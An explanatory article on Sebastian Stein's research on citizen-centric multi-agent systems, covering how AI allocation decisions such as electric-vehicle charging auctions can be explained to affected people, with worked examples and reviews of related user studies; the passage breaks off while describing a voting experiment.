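# Sebastian Stein on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect

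## What Stein says explanations are for

Sebastian Stein is a professor of multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence, at the University of Southampton. He designs systems that allocate scarce resources among many people, such as charging slots for electric vehicles or seats in shared taxis, and he argues that these systems must explain their decisions to the people affected. He is not the Sebastian Stein of the University of Glasgow, who also publishes on human-computer interaction. According to the University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI decision-making* (2020), a Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship gave him £1.4 million over five years to develop and trial "citizen-centric" AI. In *Citizen-Centric AI Systems* (2022), Stein told an industry conference that UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, awarded 15 of these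 fellowships. The money supported the research group he leads, Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS), which works mainly on energy, transport and disaster response.

### Multi-agent systems and allocation mechanisms

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers, human or software, produce a joint outcome although their interests partly conflict. For example, forty households on a street might plug in their cars each evening when the local cable can charge only ten at a time. Everyone would like a full battery by morning, but some will have to wait or leave with less.

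An allocation mechanism settles such conflicts with a rule that uses people's stated preferences to decide who gets what and at what price. *From Intelligent Agents to Trustworthy Human-Centred Multiagent Systems* (Soorati, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) describes the most famous example, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder gets the item and pays the highest losing bid. Suppose three drivers bid £9, £6 and £4 for the only free charger. The first driver gets it and pays £6. Their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by misstating what the charger is worth to them. If it is worth £9, bidding £5 would lose them a charger they could have had for £6. Bidding £12 would change the result only if a rival had bid between £9 and £12, and then they would overpay. Economists call a mechanism truthful when people can't gain by misstating their preferences.

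Real charging is harder than a single auction because cars come and go. The mechanism has to commit electricity now, before anyone knows which cars will arrive in an hour. Researchers call this problem online mechanism design, and Stein's colleagues at Southampton have studied it for years.

The driver who bid £6 sees little of this beyond the fact that they have no charger. The reason is partly a bid they cannot see and partly a pricing rule that is meant to keep people honest, a purpose they cannot tell from the result. They will probably ask why the slot went to someone else and not to them. An explanation of why one outcome happened and not another is called a contrastive explanation.

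### The citizen-centric design

Stein states his view most fully in *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* (2023), a six-page paper he wrote with Vahid Yazdanpanah, a colleague at Southampton, for the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of the field's main conference. They argue for explanations and set out a research agenda, but do not present an algorithm that generates explanations or a trial that measures their effects.

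The paper starts with a complaint that research on multi-agent systems, its authors' own field, has usually treated the people affected as passive sources of data or simple rational decision-makers. The authors want to put those people at the centre. They use the word "citizen" for anyone who uses an AI system or is directly affected by it, expert or not. The term therefore covers a driver whom the system turns away from a charger as well as the driver who gets it.

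In the design they propose, each citizen has a personal agent, software that holds their data, learns their preferences and deals with service providers for them. It might book an autonomous taxi for the morning commute, or run the heating when renewable electricity is cheap. The providers run their own algorithms and receive no more data than each transaction requires. Third parties called preference aggregators sit between the agents and the providers, anonymising data from many citizens and sharing it under transparent rules. This helps with the cold-start problem, where a new agent has almost no information about its owner, because the agent can begin from statistics about the wider population.

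This arrangement protects privacy but makes decisions harder to explain. The provider that turned a driver away has little information about that driver, and the driver's own agent has none about the rival claims. Neither can fully answer "why not me?" alone, and Stein and Yazdanpanah do not say which of them should put the answer together.

They set four requirements for such a system:

- *Citizen-aware*: it learns people's preferences, needs and constraints, from sparse data and without wearing them out with questions, while respecting their privacy.
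- *Citizen-beneficial*: it aims at outcomes that are good for citizens by their own lights, takes minority preferences into account, and offers incentives for behaviour that helps society. Some people respond to money and others to recognition, so the incentives have to vary.
- *Citizen-sensitive*: its decisions are fair and inclusive, on a standard that depends on context. People may think fixed prices fair in healthcare and still accept transport prices that move with supply.
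- *Citizen-auditable*: it can explain its decisions to those affected, and lets them feed back and change how it behaves.

### What an auditable system has to provide

To meet the last of these requirements, Stein and Yazdanpanah want explanations that let non-experts follow the reasoning behind a decision. They consider "technical annotations on the inputs and outputs" of a component insufficient, and they also want an explanation to convey the system's main purpose. For example, a driver might learn from a charging scheduler that they were placed fourteenth in the queue because their battery was 60 per cent full and they planned to leave at eight. The driver could check those facts, but would not know whether the scheduler was designed to get as many cars as possible on the road by morning or to earn the operator as much as possible. That purpose may well affect what the driver thinks of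 being fourteenth.

After receiving an explanation, all stakeholders should be able to take part in a continuous feedback loop through which they adapt the system to their ethical preferences. This draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "soft ethics", the choices that remain open once everyone has complied with the rules. Authorities set the legal limits on the system's behaviour, and users decide how it should behave within them. A street might choose to put night-shift nurses first in the charging queue, for example, but it could not exclude a family because of its religion. Explanations may also help when something goes wrong, since they can feed into computational methods for working out who was responsible.

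The paper describes users personalising a system to suit their own preferences, which is simple enough for a thermostat in a house with one occupant. But in a queue for chargers, a driver who tunes the system to favour long commutes takes electricity from a neighbour. The paper brings in social choice theory, the study of rules for combining many people's preferences, to aggregate what people want from a service. It does not work out how the theory would settle a disagreement about the ethics of the service itself.

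### Two arguments for explaining decisions

Two separate arguments support the demand for explanations, and Stein and Yazdanpanah do not pull them apart. One concerns acceptance, meaning people's willingness to go along with a decision or use a system:

1. Large AI systems deliver their benefits only if citizens accept them.
2. Citizens accept a system only if they trust it, that is, if they are willing to rely on it.
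3. Citizens are more likely to trust a system when they understand how it decides.
4. So a system that is to deliver its benefits should explain its decisions.

Stein links AI's benefits to trust in almost everything he has written on the subject. In CCAIS's *Putting people at the centre of artificial intelligence systems*, a statement under his name, he writes that AI's benefits depend on whether citizens can trust it. The link between trust and understanding is less prominent, but it appears in the 2023 paper, which says that greater transparency is expected to help establish trust.

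All three premises are empirical, and the paper tests none of them. The link between benefits and acceptance looks the safest for allocation systems, because a mechanism cannot allocate well if few people report their preferences or many lie about them. But a monopoly provider may still operate with users who comply only grudgingly. That possibility also counts against the claim that people accept only what they trust, since someone with one charger within reach will probably use it whatever they think of its operator. The step from understanding to trust is the most open to doubt. Stein and Yazdanpanah themselves suggest reputation systems, which can build trust without any explanation by letting people find services through contacts they trust. Researchers have since tested parts of this chain in experiments.

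The other argument concerns oversight:

1. Citizens should be able to monitor and correct systems that make decisions about them.
2. People cannot monitor or correct what they do not understand.
3. Explanations can give non-experts the understanding they need.
4. So systems that make decisions about citizens should explain them.

The opening premise is a value judgement, and no experiment could settle it. The next is partly a matter of what "monitor" means, but it also has empirical content, and as a general claim it is too strong. For example, *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, an earlier paper by Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, describes a user who teaches a smart thermostat by changing the setting whenever the room feels too hot. The user can correct the device without understanding anything about it, because they can feel when the temperature is wrong. But when an AI allocates charging,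 a driver who goes without a charge cannot tell from that alone whether the rule was unfair or the night was busy. The premise is therefore more plausible in the area Stein works in than it is for AI in general. The 2023 paper does not test whether explanations give non-experts enough understanding, which is also an empirical question.

An explanation can succeed by one argument and fail by the other. Suppose an honest explanation reveals that a scheduler favours whoever pays most, and drivers trust the scheduler less as a result. The explanation fails on the acceptance argument but succeeds on the oversight argument. The reverse would be true of a false explanation that reassured the drivers.

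### Trust that a system has not earned

A serious objection is that if explanations raise trust, they may also raise it in systems that do not deserve it. Nothing guarantees that users' trust in a system will match its trustworthiness, meaning whether it merits that trust. Stein has been aware of this danger for some time. Ramchurn and colleagues cite accidents in which drivers of self-driving cars trusted the vehicle so much that they slept or watched videos. They also cite a 2020 finding by Slack and colleagues that standard tools which use explanations to detect bias are easy to fool. An operator could presumably exploit that weakness to make a biased system look unbiased.

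Stein and Yazdanpanah answer briefly that trustworthiness is "a dynamic notion that needs to be calibrated". Strictly, trust needs calibrating, so that people rely on a system as much as it deserves and no more. CCAIS's *Vision* expresses the same idea, describing the group's goal as "trusted (and trustworthy)" systems.

As an aim, this meets the objection, but it somewhat weakens the acceptance argument, because an explanation that calibrates trust will sometimes lower it, and a poor system with good explanations should lose users. The paper also gives no way to measure whether trust is well calibrated. Its practical suggestions are to train and audit developers, monitor providers, and study auditing tools and standards together with lawyers and social scientists. Most of that is work for professionals, so much of the protection against misplaced trust would come from them rather than from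 what an individual citizen understands.

### Explainability for developers, transparency for users

The remark about calibration came out of CCAIS's *Citizen Centric AI Systems Workshop* (2022), held in London on 28 September. Representatives of 15 organisations from industry, academia and government discussed whether the citizen-centric idea was sound and what research it needed. They considered uses in clean transport, home energy, voice-based services and recommendations from trusted contacts.

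One concern was that software developers mostly write documentation for other developers. The discussion suggested that product owners and end users would need something more. Stein and Yazdanpanah therefore distinguished two kinds of information. Function-oriented explainability is for developers and covers how a component works and how robust, accurate and reliable it is. Purpose-oriented transparency is for end users and covers what a system is for and how well it performs in a particular context. For the charging scheduler, a developer might want the error rate of the demand forecast and a description of what happens when a sensor fails. A driver might want to know what the schedule is meant to achieve and how often people leave with the charge they asked for.

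The authors present the distinction as something to investigate. The evidence for it is modest, since it comes from a day's discussion among invited professionals rather than from the end users whose needs are in question. Stein and Yazdanpanah say they also received feedback on their ideas from non-expert users, but they do not report it.

Both kinds of information describe a system in general, but the driver who bid £6 wants to know about one decision. Even if a scheduler's purpose and excellent service record were published, that driver could still have no idea why they went without. Purpose-oriented transparency is therefore not enough to meet the auditability requirement, which includes the reasoning behind decisions.

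### Decisions that come in sequences

Even a good explanation of one decision may miss what matters to the person affected. CCAIS writes in its account of the fellowship that most work on explainability and fairness deals with "simple one-shot problems". The group says it is studying sequences of decisions, in which an action can have long-term consequences, including for fairness, that are not apparent at the time.

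In the example of the forty households, one family waits on Monday because a neighbour has to leave earlier, and on Tuesday because another neighbour's battery is nearly empty. Each night's reason is sound, but by Friday the same family has waited five times, and five accurate explanations would not have revealed the pattern. To reveal it, the system would have to report on its own history and on how tonight's decision affects tomorrow's. Learning makes this harder. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that systems often retrain on data from the people they influence, so a reason that was accurate in March may no longer describe how the system decides in June.

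CCAIS describes the literature in a statement of what the group is working on, and does not support the description with a survey. Stein and his co-authors had noticed similar gaps in related research. Ramchurn and colleagues observed that most research on explanation dealt with machine learning and neglected other forms of AI, and Soorati and colleagues found that research on responsibility also concentrated on single interactions.

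### How the view developed

In 2021 Stein emphasised checking that systems were safe. Ramchurn and colleagues wrote about teams of people and machines, such as drones and their operators in a disaster. These teams have too many possible states for engineers to verify their behaviour in advance. The paper proposed explanations that combine a team's operating principles with a summary of how it behaves in simulation, so that a user can ask what-if questions. It also discussed audit trails that record each piece of data and each decision, but warned that analysing these records soon becomes unmanageable in large systems. These ideas are part of the oversight argument, but the work already included the personal agent, mainly as a way to protect privacy.

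The four requirements had their names by 2022, when Soorati and colleagues listed them in nearly the form they would take a year later, with clear explanations and a continuous feedback loop under "citizen-auditable". Their diagram of the system shows personal agents and a service provider, but not the preference aggregators that Ramchurn and colleagues had proposed in 2021 and that appear in the 2023 paper's diagram. In his conference slides that year, Stein listed as an open question how to explain the decisions of complex algorithms to citizens.

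In May 2024, Sarah Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Stein offered a more institutional version of the requirements to the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee as a framework for government. In CCAIS's *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team*, auditability includes reviews of decisions after the fact and accessible tools for feedback and complaints. The three also allow citizens' representatives to do the monitoring, and suggest that non-profit data trusts could speak for communities. This is a significant concession to practicality, because the oversight argument no longer requires every citizen to understand a system if a representative can audit it on everyone's behalf.

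Stein has since returned to the subject of public acceptance. He opened a January 2025 workshop by asking how to ensure that AI's potential benefits are realised. CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems Workshop 2025* (2025) connected this question to the public's rather negative view of AI and concluded that the technology had to be acceptable as well as beneficial. *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2025) proposes using language models to pass feedback between citizens and systems. *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026* (Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri, Du and colleagues, 2026), which Stein co-edited, extends the concern to AI that mediates access to public services, finance and healthcare.

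*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, February 2026), which Stein co-authored, bears on whether explanations produce understanding at all. The researchers look back on three workshops, with 8, 6 and 43 participants, and ask whether experts and lay people speak the same language. Words such as "agent" and "artificial intelligence" had no settled meaning among those present. The researchers began the two workshops for the general public with a short introduction to AI, and they acknowledge that this may have nudged participants towards the researchers' own view of it. These are the organisers' reflections, and they did not measure comprehension, but anyone who had to explain a charging decision to a retiree in a computer scientist's terms would face the same language problem.

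## How an allocation decision can be explained

When a route planner recommends a charging stop to one driver, the recommendation is easy to explain. The stop adds ten minutes but saves £6, and the driver asked for a cheap journey. But when forty households compete for ten charging places, one household's result depends largely on what the other thirty-nine wanted. The household cannot see those preferences, and the result may be bad for it.

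*Explainability in Mechanism Design*, by Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, surveys research on explaining outcomes of this second kind. They write that an explanation for a single user has to show that the choice was the best one for that user. With many users, often no choice is best for everyone, and people also disagree about what would be socially acceptable. Several outcomes may then be defensible, and all of them are easy to challenge, so an explanation has to address the faults of the alternatives as well as the merits of the chosen outcome.

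They give the example of three housemates who share a total rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two rooms at nothing. One solution gives all three their favourite room but charges the first housemate the whole $3. Economists call this solution envy-free, because nobody would prefer another person's room at that person's rent. The first housemate gains nothing by paying $3 for a room they value at $3, but would also gain nothing from a free room they don't want. An explanation that cites envy-freeness would be accurate, but the first housemate would probably still object to paying everyone's rent.

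The survey separates justifications, which show that an outcome meets accepted norms such as envy-freeness, from explanations in a narrower sense, which give a system's reasons for what it did. Most of the research so far concerns justifications. Of the 19 works in the survey's main table, nine are about voting, and none is about auctions or vehicle charging.

Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues want explanations to increase users' satisfaction. They write that an explanation should argue that the mechanism as a whole followed fair principles, and that a dissatisfied participant "needs to make peace with it". Stein's auditability requirement is a different test, because an explanation that leaves a driver dissatisfied may still have exposed a real fault. The survey treats auditors, who check that decisions follow the rules, as a separate audience from the participants, whereas Stein has participants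 do some of that checking themselves.

### Three drivers and two slots

In an invented example, Amir, Beth and Carl value charging their cars tonight at £10, £8 and £5, and bid those amounts for two charging slots. The two highest bidders each win a slot and pay the highest losing bid, so Amir and Beth pay £5 each. Carl asks why he didn't get a slot.

The contrastive answer is that a bid above £8 would have won. This is true, but it reveals Beth's bid. Carl may not know whether Beth or Amir bid £8, but on a small street he could probably guess. Amir and Beth can also work out Carl's bid from the £5 on their bills if they know the pricing rule and can see that only he missed out.

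The operator could tell Carl only that two drivers bid more than he did. That protects the exact bids, but Carl would have to trust the operator. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues describe some compromises, such as one by Gal and colleagues, who showed housemates slightly altered versions of one another's valuations. This could mislead people in an auction, because if Carl saw Beth's £8 bid as £7.50, he would get the wrong threshold. An auditor who saw all three bids could confirm the result without revealing them, but people may want to see the figures themselves. In a study of rent division by Lee and colleagues, which the survey also covers, participants thought the result was unfair when they saw only their own outcome, and fair when they saw everyone's preferences and outcomes.

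Carl can use the threshold to check that the operator followed the pricing rule, but not to improve his bid. Someone refused a bank loan can sometimes learn what to change before applying again, but according to the survey, explanations in mechanism design cannot offer this. If Carl had bid £9, he would have won, but he would have paid Beth's £8 for a charge worth £5 to him. The pricing rule removes any gain from lying, so he could not have gained by bidding differently even if he had known the threshold.

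Now suppose the operator sells only one slot and holds the other for a driver it expects at seven o'clock. It forecasts an 80 per cent chance that this driver will come and estimates that the charge would be worth £12 to them. Holding the slot is therefore worth £9.60 on average (0.8 × £12), more than Beth's £8 bid. The driver never comes, so the slot stays empty all evening while Beth and Carl go without. Amir pays £8 instead of £5, because the highest losing bid is now Beth's.

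Beth lost the second slot because of a forecast that another driver would probably turn up, not because someone had outbid her. An explanation has to give that forecast as it stood when the operator made the decision, because the decision looks like a mistake if judged only by what happened afterwards. One evening cannot show whether the 80 per cent was right, since even with a perfect forecast of 80 per cent, the slot would be empty one time in five. The figure matters because holding the slot made sense only if the chance was above two in three (£8 ÷ £12). To check it, Beth or an auditor would need the logged forecast and a record of how often drivers turned up on other evenings with the same forecast. This is a small example of CCAIS's point that decisions come in sequences. The operator can tell Beth that she would have needed to bid more than £9.60 without revealing any neighbour's bid.

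### What Stein's group has proposed and built

EVtonomy is a web app that plans charging stops for long journeys, and Stein's group has since turned it into a spin-out company. Augustin, Shafipour and Stein (2024), in *EVtonomy*, explain how it works. Drivers enter their car and say how much they care about cost and about time, which gives two weights between 0 and 1. The app then scores possible stops as

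score = (time weight × time) + (cost weight × cost),

where time includes both driving and charging, and a lower score is better. To this it adds an optimistic estimate for the rest of the journey, which assumes the cheapest and fastest charging from there on. A standard search method called A* uses the totals to find a route.

The driver sees a map of the recommended route and its stops, with the name, charging speed and cost of each stop in a pop-up window. These facts help the driver judge a stop, but they don't explain why the app recommended it over another. The app could use the score to explain this by showing the runner-up, the difference in minutes and pounds, and the driver's own weights, without revealing anyone else's preferences. Augustin and colleagues do not describe such a feature, and they report no user study.

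A related method learns people's preferences instead of asking them to state them. In *Personalised electric vehicle routing using online estimators*, Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu (2024) describe an agent that offers a driver several routes and updates its estimate of the driver's preferences from their choices. In tests using real preference data from drivers, the agent found the best routes after a small number of queries. These tests evaluated the recommendations and do not show whether drivers understood them.

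The group also has a chatbot, Sparky, for its FEVER project. CCAIS's *Future Electric Vehicle Energy Networks supporting Renewables (FEVER)* (2023) describes charging stations that run on renewable energy without a grid connection. According to CCAIS's *George Hutchinson*, a profile of a student who worked on the chatbot, Sparky tells users about the project and its benefits and gives usage information to help them judge when a charger will be free. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from material found by a search. The information Sparky gives is close to purpose-oriented transparency. The profile doesn't mention any explanations of why a particular driver did or did not get a charge, or any test of the chatbot.

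Li and colleagues give language models a larger role in their framework, first published in 2024. The models make a multi-agent system easier for citizens to use, carry feedback in both directions and let people take part as circumstances change. The abstract lists better explainability as a research challenge, along with modelling individual citizens, protecting their interests and improving security. It describes no test of explanations and no safeguard to keep them faithful to how the system reached its decision.

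Faithfulness is a serious problem for this approach. A language model might generate a plausible but false explanation for Beth, such as that demand was unusually high. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent rationale may increase acceptance of a recommendation without identifying its real basis. They want users to be able to challenge an explanation's premises and see how that changes the conclusion. They also suggest combining language models with formal methods of argumentation, which set explicit rules for when one claim defeats another. The language model extracts arguments from text and puts the results into ordinary language, while the interface keeps links to the evidence. In Beth's case, the scheduler would supply the logged forecast and the £9.60 threshold, and the model would only phrase them.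 This safeguard is partial because, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, the formal guarantees hold only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete.

Stein's group has also worked on who is to blame when something goes wrong. *Computational Responsibility for Trustworthy Citizen-Centric AI*, by Yazdanpanah, Williams and Stein, proposes two kinds of model. Backward-looking models analyse data after a failure to identify who may be liable and to what extent. After a crash involving an autonomous vehicle, for example, they could help a court decide whether the software or the hardware failed, or whether the manufacturer had left out adequate safeguards. Forward-looking models help developers check before deployment whether a system can do its tasks safely, such as whether a voice assistant might breach its users' privacy. A backward-looking model might trace Beth's empty slot to a faulty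 forecast, which would help her to complain. But the paper is a short proposal illustrated with examples, and it presents no test and no method for explaining decisions to the people affected.

Stein and Yazdanpanah left open who should assemble an explanation when no single agent has all the information. Matteo Baldoni of the University of Turin and his colleagues suggest an answer in the *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026*. In their example, a traveller's request for a shared ride goes unmet. "No vehicle was available" may be correct, but it omits that the traveller needed an accessible vehicle, that one accessible vehicle had a fault, and that a public policy had given the others to passengers with higher priority. Baldoni and colleagues would give some agents the right to request an account and others the duty to provide one. The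 traveller's agent would ask the dispatcher, which would collect accounts from the vehicles and the policy agents and combine them into an answer. The proposal is conceptual. A dispatcher in Carl's case would still have to decide how much of Beth's bid to pass on.

Stein's publication record also suggests that generating explanations has not been a main line of his research. The online bibliography *Sebastian Stein* lists 117 of his papers from 2006 to late 2025, and none has a title about generating explanations, although a paper can contain a method that its title does not mention. *EVMapSim* (Georgiou, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), one of his newer papers, presents a tool for studying charging networks. It simulates more than 10,000 electric vehicles on British roads to study how charger failures affect drivers, but it does not explain decisions to them. The group does have a postdoctoral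 researcher, Zhaoxing Li, whose specialisms include language models and explainable AI, according to CCAIS's *Dr Zhaoxing Li*.

### AITA, a method that answers objections

Researchers at Arizona State University have built a system that generates explanations of allocations, and have tested it on people. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024), in *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?*, call it AITA, short for AI Task Allocator. It divides tasks among the members of a team and answers anyone who objects. As with charging slots, a better deal for one person usually means a worse one for somebody else. The method has five steps:

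1. *Costs.* AITA starts from the cost of each task to each person, which reflects both skill and preference, and from a measure of the team's overall performance. Zahedi and colleagues assume that it has the true figures. Team members know their own costs and can only estimate other people's.
2. *Simulated negotiation.* AITA makes the first offer. If anyone rejects it, the next person proposes whichever remaining allocation is cheapest for them, and so on in turn. A discount factor accounts for the time that each extra round takes.
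3. *Proposal.* The program works backwards from the last possible offer to find each person's best choice at every point. The result is what game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody can do better at any stage by changing only their own choice. AITA proposes this allocation to the real team.
4. *Objection.* A dissatisfied member names an alternative that would suit them better and that they think the others would accept. In their experiments, Zahedi and colleagues assume that people consider only alternatives that move a single task.
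5. *Replay.* The program reruns the negotiation with the true costs, starting from the alternative and leaving out its own original proposal. The explanation shows where that negotiation ends and what the objector would have to do.

In the paper's example, two people share five tasks. AITA gives the first person tasks 1, 3 and 4, and the second person tasks 2 and 5. The second person asks to do only task 5. In the replay, that offer fails, and so does AITA's offer of tasks 4 and 5. The first person then proposes that the second do tasks 2, 4 and 5, and both accept. The second person would therefore have ended up with three tasks instead of two.

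The replay uses the same costs and the same kind of reasoning as the original decision, so it reflects that decision more closely than a language model's free-form explanation would. It also reveals less than a full table of everyone's costs, though the objector learns which offers a colleague would refuse.

Zahedi and colleagues argue that a replay can always show that the objector would do no better. Their proof is only a sketch, and it treats the replay as equivalent to the original negotiation, although the replay has a different opening offer and one fewer allocation. The guarantee also makes the replay less useful for audit. If the system has underestimated how hard task 2 is for someone with an injured hand, it will use the same wrong figure in the replay and reject a justified complaint. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that an objection could instead start a conversation about preferences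 missing from the system, but they leave this for future work.

They also simulated how long the explanations would be. With two people and five projects there are 32 possible allocations, so a replay could run to 31 steps, but the longest had eight. Replays grew longer when people underestimated their colleagues' costs. People who overestimated them expected others to refuse any change, so they had no objection to raise. Charging would involve far more possibilities, since there are more than 847 million ways to choose ten households out of forty. An operator would need a version that does not examine them all.

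The human studies used imaginary scenarios. In the first, 38 engineering and computer science students played a sous-chef dividing kitchen work with a chef, and a senior student dividing a class project with a junior one. In the kitchen scenario, 84.2 per cent thought AITA's allocation was fair, as did 86.4 per cent in the class project. In the second study, 40 graduate students divided the work of writing a paper, and only 55 per cent thought the allocation was fair.

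Only the participants who objected rated explanations. In the first study they compared the replay with a bare statement that the others would reject their alternative, and with a full table of costs for every allocation. The average ratings, out of five, appear in an earlier version of the paper, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati's *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (2020):

| Scenario | Explanation | Understandable | Convincing |
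|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.33 |
| Kitchen | Full cost table | 4.3 | 4 |
| Kitchen | Replay | 4.5 | 4 |
| Class project | Bare statement | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Class project | Full cost table | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Class project | Replay | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Across the two scenarios, the explanations differed significantly in how convincing they were (p = 0.001) but not in how understandable they were (p = 0.96). The replay ranked as the most convincing and the bare statement as the least. The tests used only 27 ratings, nine for each explanation, and don't establish that the replay is more convincing than the full cost table, which tied with it in the kitchen scenario. In the second study, the 18 or so objectors saw only the replay, and on average found it understandable and moderately convincing.

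The low scores for the bare statement are mildly reassuring, since they suggest that people don't find an explanation convincing merely because it is easy to follow. But Zahedi and colleagues didn't include a comparison group of people who objected and were given no explanation, so the ratings cannot show whether the replay made anyone more willing to accept the allocation. Participants also rated how understandable the explanations were, but they weren't tested on whether they had understood them.

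## Experiments on understanding, trust and acceptance

Stein has co-authored controlled experiments that relate to two parts of his case. One tested whether ordinary users could understand how a computer-vision system works from on-screen feedback. The others tested how well people could express their preferences in a charging market. None measured whether an explanation makes someone accept an allocation that went against them. Other researchers have tested that more directly, with conflicting results.

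### Accurate feedback that people misread

Some phone apps that recognise objects show coloured dots over the camera image while they work. Each dot marks a keypoint, a spot distinctive enough for the algorithm to look for again in another picture. The dots accurately record one step in the processing. *Evaluating the Effect of Feedback from Different Computer Vision Processing Stages* (Kittley-Davies, Alqaraawi and colleagues, 2019), which Stein co-authored, tested whether people without technical training could make sense of the dots.

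Participants made short stop-motion animations by moving a cardboard character across a printed background and photographing it with a handheld tablet. The app lined up each photo with the previous one by matching keypoints, which worked only if the background had plenty of distinctive detail. On a plain background, the app might hold the character still and distort the scenery. In the first task the background almost always worked, and in the second it always failed. In the third and fourth tasks, participants chose one of three backgrounds and explained their choice.

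Forty people took part, ten in each of four groups, and none of them had a technical education, job or hobby. One group saw only the camera image. Another saw a dot for every keypoint the app had found, and another saw dots only for keypoints that the app had matched with the previous photo. The last group had a split screen that showed the live image beside the aligned result. Nobody told participants what the feedback meant, because users of commercial apps don't usually get an explanation either. Three researchers then judged whether each answer showed an understanding that distinctive detail helps the app. Each group gave 20 answers:

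| Feedback | Answers showing correct understanding |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| All keypoints | 8 |
| Matched keypoints only | 14 |
| Split screen with the aligned result | 16 |

The groups differed significantly (p = 0.04), with a Cramér's V of 0.32 on a scale of association from 0 to 1, but this is fairly weak evidence. The test treated the 80 answers as independent, although each person gave two, and neither task showed a significant difference on its own. The researchers also added the last two groups afterwards to make sense of the first two groups' results. A gap of two answers is too small to show that the full set of dots was worse than no feedback.

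The interviews show more about what went wrong. Three of the ten people who saw every keypoint thought the dots marked the moving character. Two of them chose the plainest background in the third task, expecting the app to find the character more easily there. One was puzzled that dots kept appearing on a cloud, but kept the theory. Kittley-Davies and colleagues concluded that people tend to interpret feedback about an intermediate step as feedback about the outcome.

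The same thing could happen with a charging app. If it showed Beth an accurate forecast of an 80 per cent chance that another driver would arrive, she might mistake that figure for her own chance of getting a charge.

This is an extrapolation, since the study was about image alignment and its participants weren't competing for anything. But it casts doubt on the assumption behind Stein's trust argument that an accurate explanation produces understanding. It also gives modest support to Stein and Yazdanpanah's view that technical annotations on a component are not enough, because people did better with feedback that was closer to the final result. However, half of the split-screen group found even that feedback distracting or unhelpful.

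The study also shows why researchers should not infer understanding from successful use. Everyone who received no feedback chose a suitable background both times, but only half of their answers showed that they knew why it was suitable, and some had chosen one just because they liked the picture.

### Stating preferences in Bid2Charge

Many proposed markets for electric vehicle charging assume that drivers can say exactly what each amount of electricity is worth to them. *Bid2Charge* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption with an online game, and *Market Interfaces for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2017) reported the full results.

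*Evaluating Market User Interfaces for Electric Vehicle Charging using Bid2Charge*, a shorter account by Stein, Gerding and colleagues, shows how hard the task is. A driver with an empty battery has three possible trips tomorrow. The trip to work is certain, is worth $20 and takes 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) there and back. A trip to the gym has a 50 per cent chance, is worth $5 and takes 4 kWh. An emergency visit to a customer has a 5 per cent chance, is worth $200 and takes 7 kWh. Work and the gym together take 6 kWh.

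The first 3 kWh are worth nothing to this driver, because they aren't enough for any trip. With 4 kWh the driver could reach the gym, which is worth $2.50 on average (0.5 × $5), and 5 kWh are worth $20. With 7 kWh, the driver would visit the customer if the emergency arose and otherwise go to work and perhaps the gym:

(0.05 × $200) + (0.95 × $22.50) = $31.38.

Few people would do this sum before plugging in their car.

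In the game, players drove an electric delivery van. Each simulated day they saw which jobs might come up, bid for electricity, and then found out which jobs were available. The researchers randomly gave each player one of three ways to bid. The simplest offered three prices, such as $1, $2 or $4 per kWh. The second let players enter a single price per kWh and a maximum quantity. The third, the "fully expressive" interface, let them put a separate value on every quantity. In theory, players with the third interface could always do at least as well as the others, because it allows every bid that the other two interfaces allow.

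In practice, players with the fully expressive interface did worst. In the first experiment, 130 online workers played for 30 simulated days. Average profit was $91.93 with three prices, $91.38 with a single price and $66.96 with the fully expressive interface. Players also spent longer on the auctions with the fully expressive interface than with three prices (689 seconds against 502).

In the second experiment, 189 workers played three ten-day games. In the first game, players with a single price made an average profit of $26.80, about 70 per cent more than the $15.60 made by players with the fully expressive interface. The latter group improved with practice but never overtook the former. The first experiment had also suggested that the single-price interface could cut electricity use by about 20 per cent for the same profit, but this did not recur in the second.

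These experiments test how people state preferences rather than how they respond to explanations. Players read the rules, passed a short quiz and learned how much electricity they had won, but got no explanation for the amount. They also bid against randomly generated prices, so no one lost out to another person. The closest measure of acceptance was a survey question in the second experiment about whether players would be happy to use such an auction to charge a real car. Players with the fully expressive interface gave somewhat more negative answers than those with three prices, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.07) and the average ratings did not differ significantly.

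The results mainly concern the first premise of Stein's trust argument, that AI systems deliver their benefits only if citizens accept them. Acceptance may be necessary, but Bid2Charge shows that it isn't sufficient. People can take part willingly and honestly and still lose much of the benefit because they can't work out what to ask for. The outcome of a simple bid might also be easier to explain, though Stein and colleagues did not test this. For example, an operator could tell a driver who had chosen $2 per kWh that the price that night had reached $3.

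### Whether explanations change acceptance

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, who surveyed explanations in mechanism design, have also tested some on people who did not get their first choice. In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022), they showed 465 online workers in the United States the result of an invented vote on three cereal brands. Each participant played one of 29 voters and received a ranking of the brands to treat as their own. The winner was always second or third in that ranking. A win for their second choice earned them twice the bonus of a win for their third, and a win for their first would have doubled it again, so they had a small but real reason to be disappointed.

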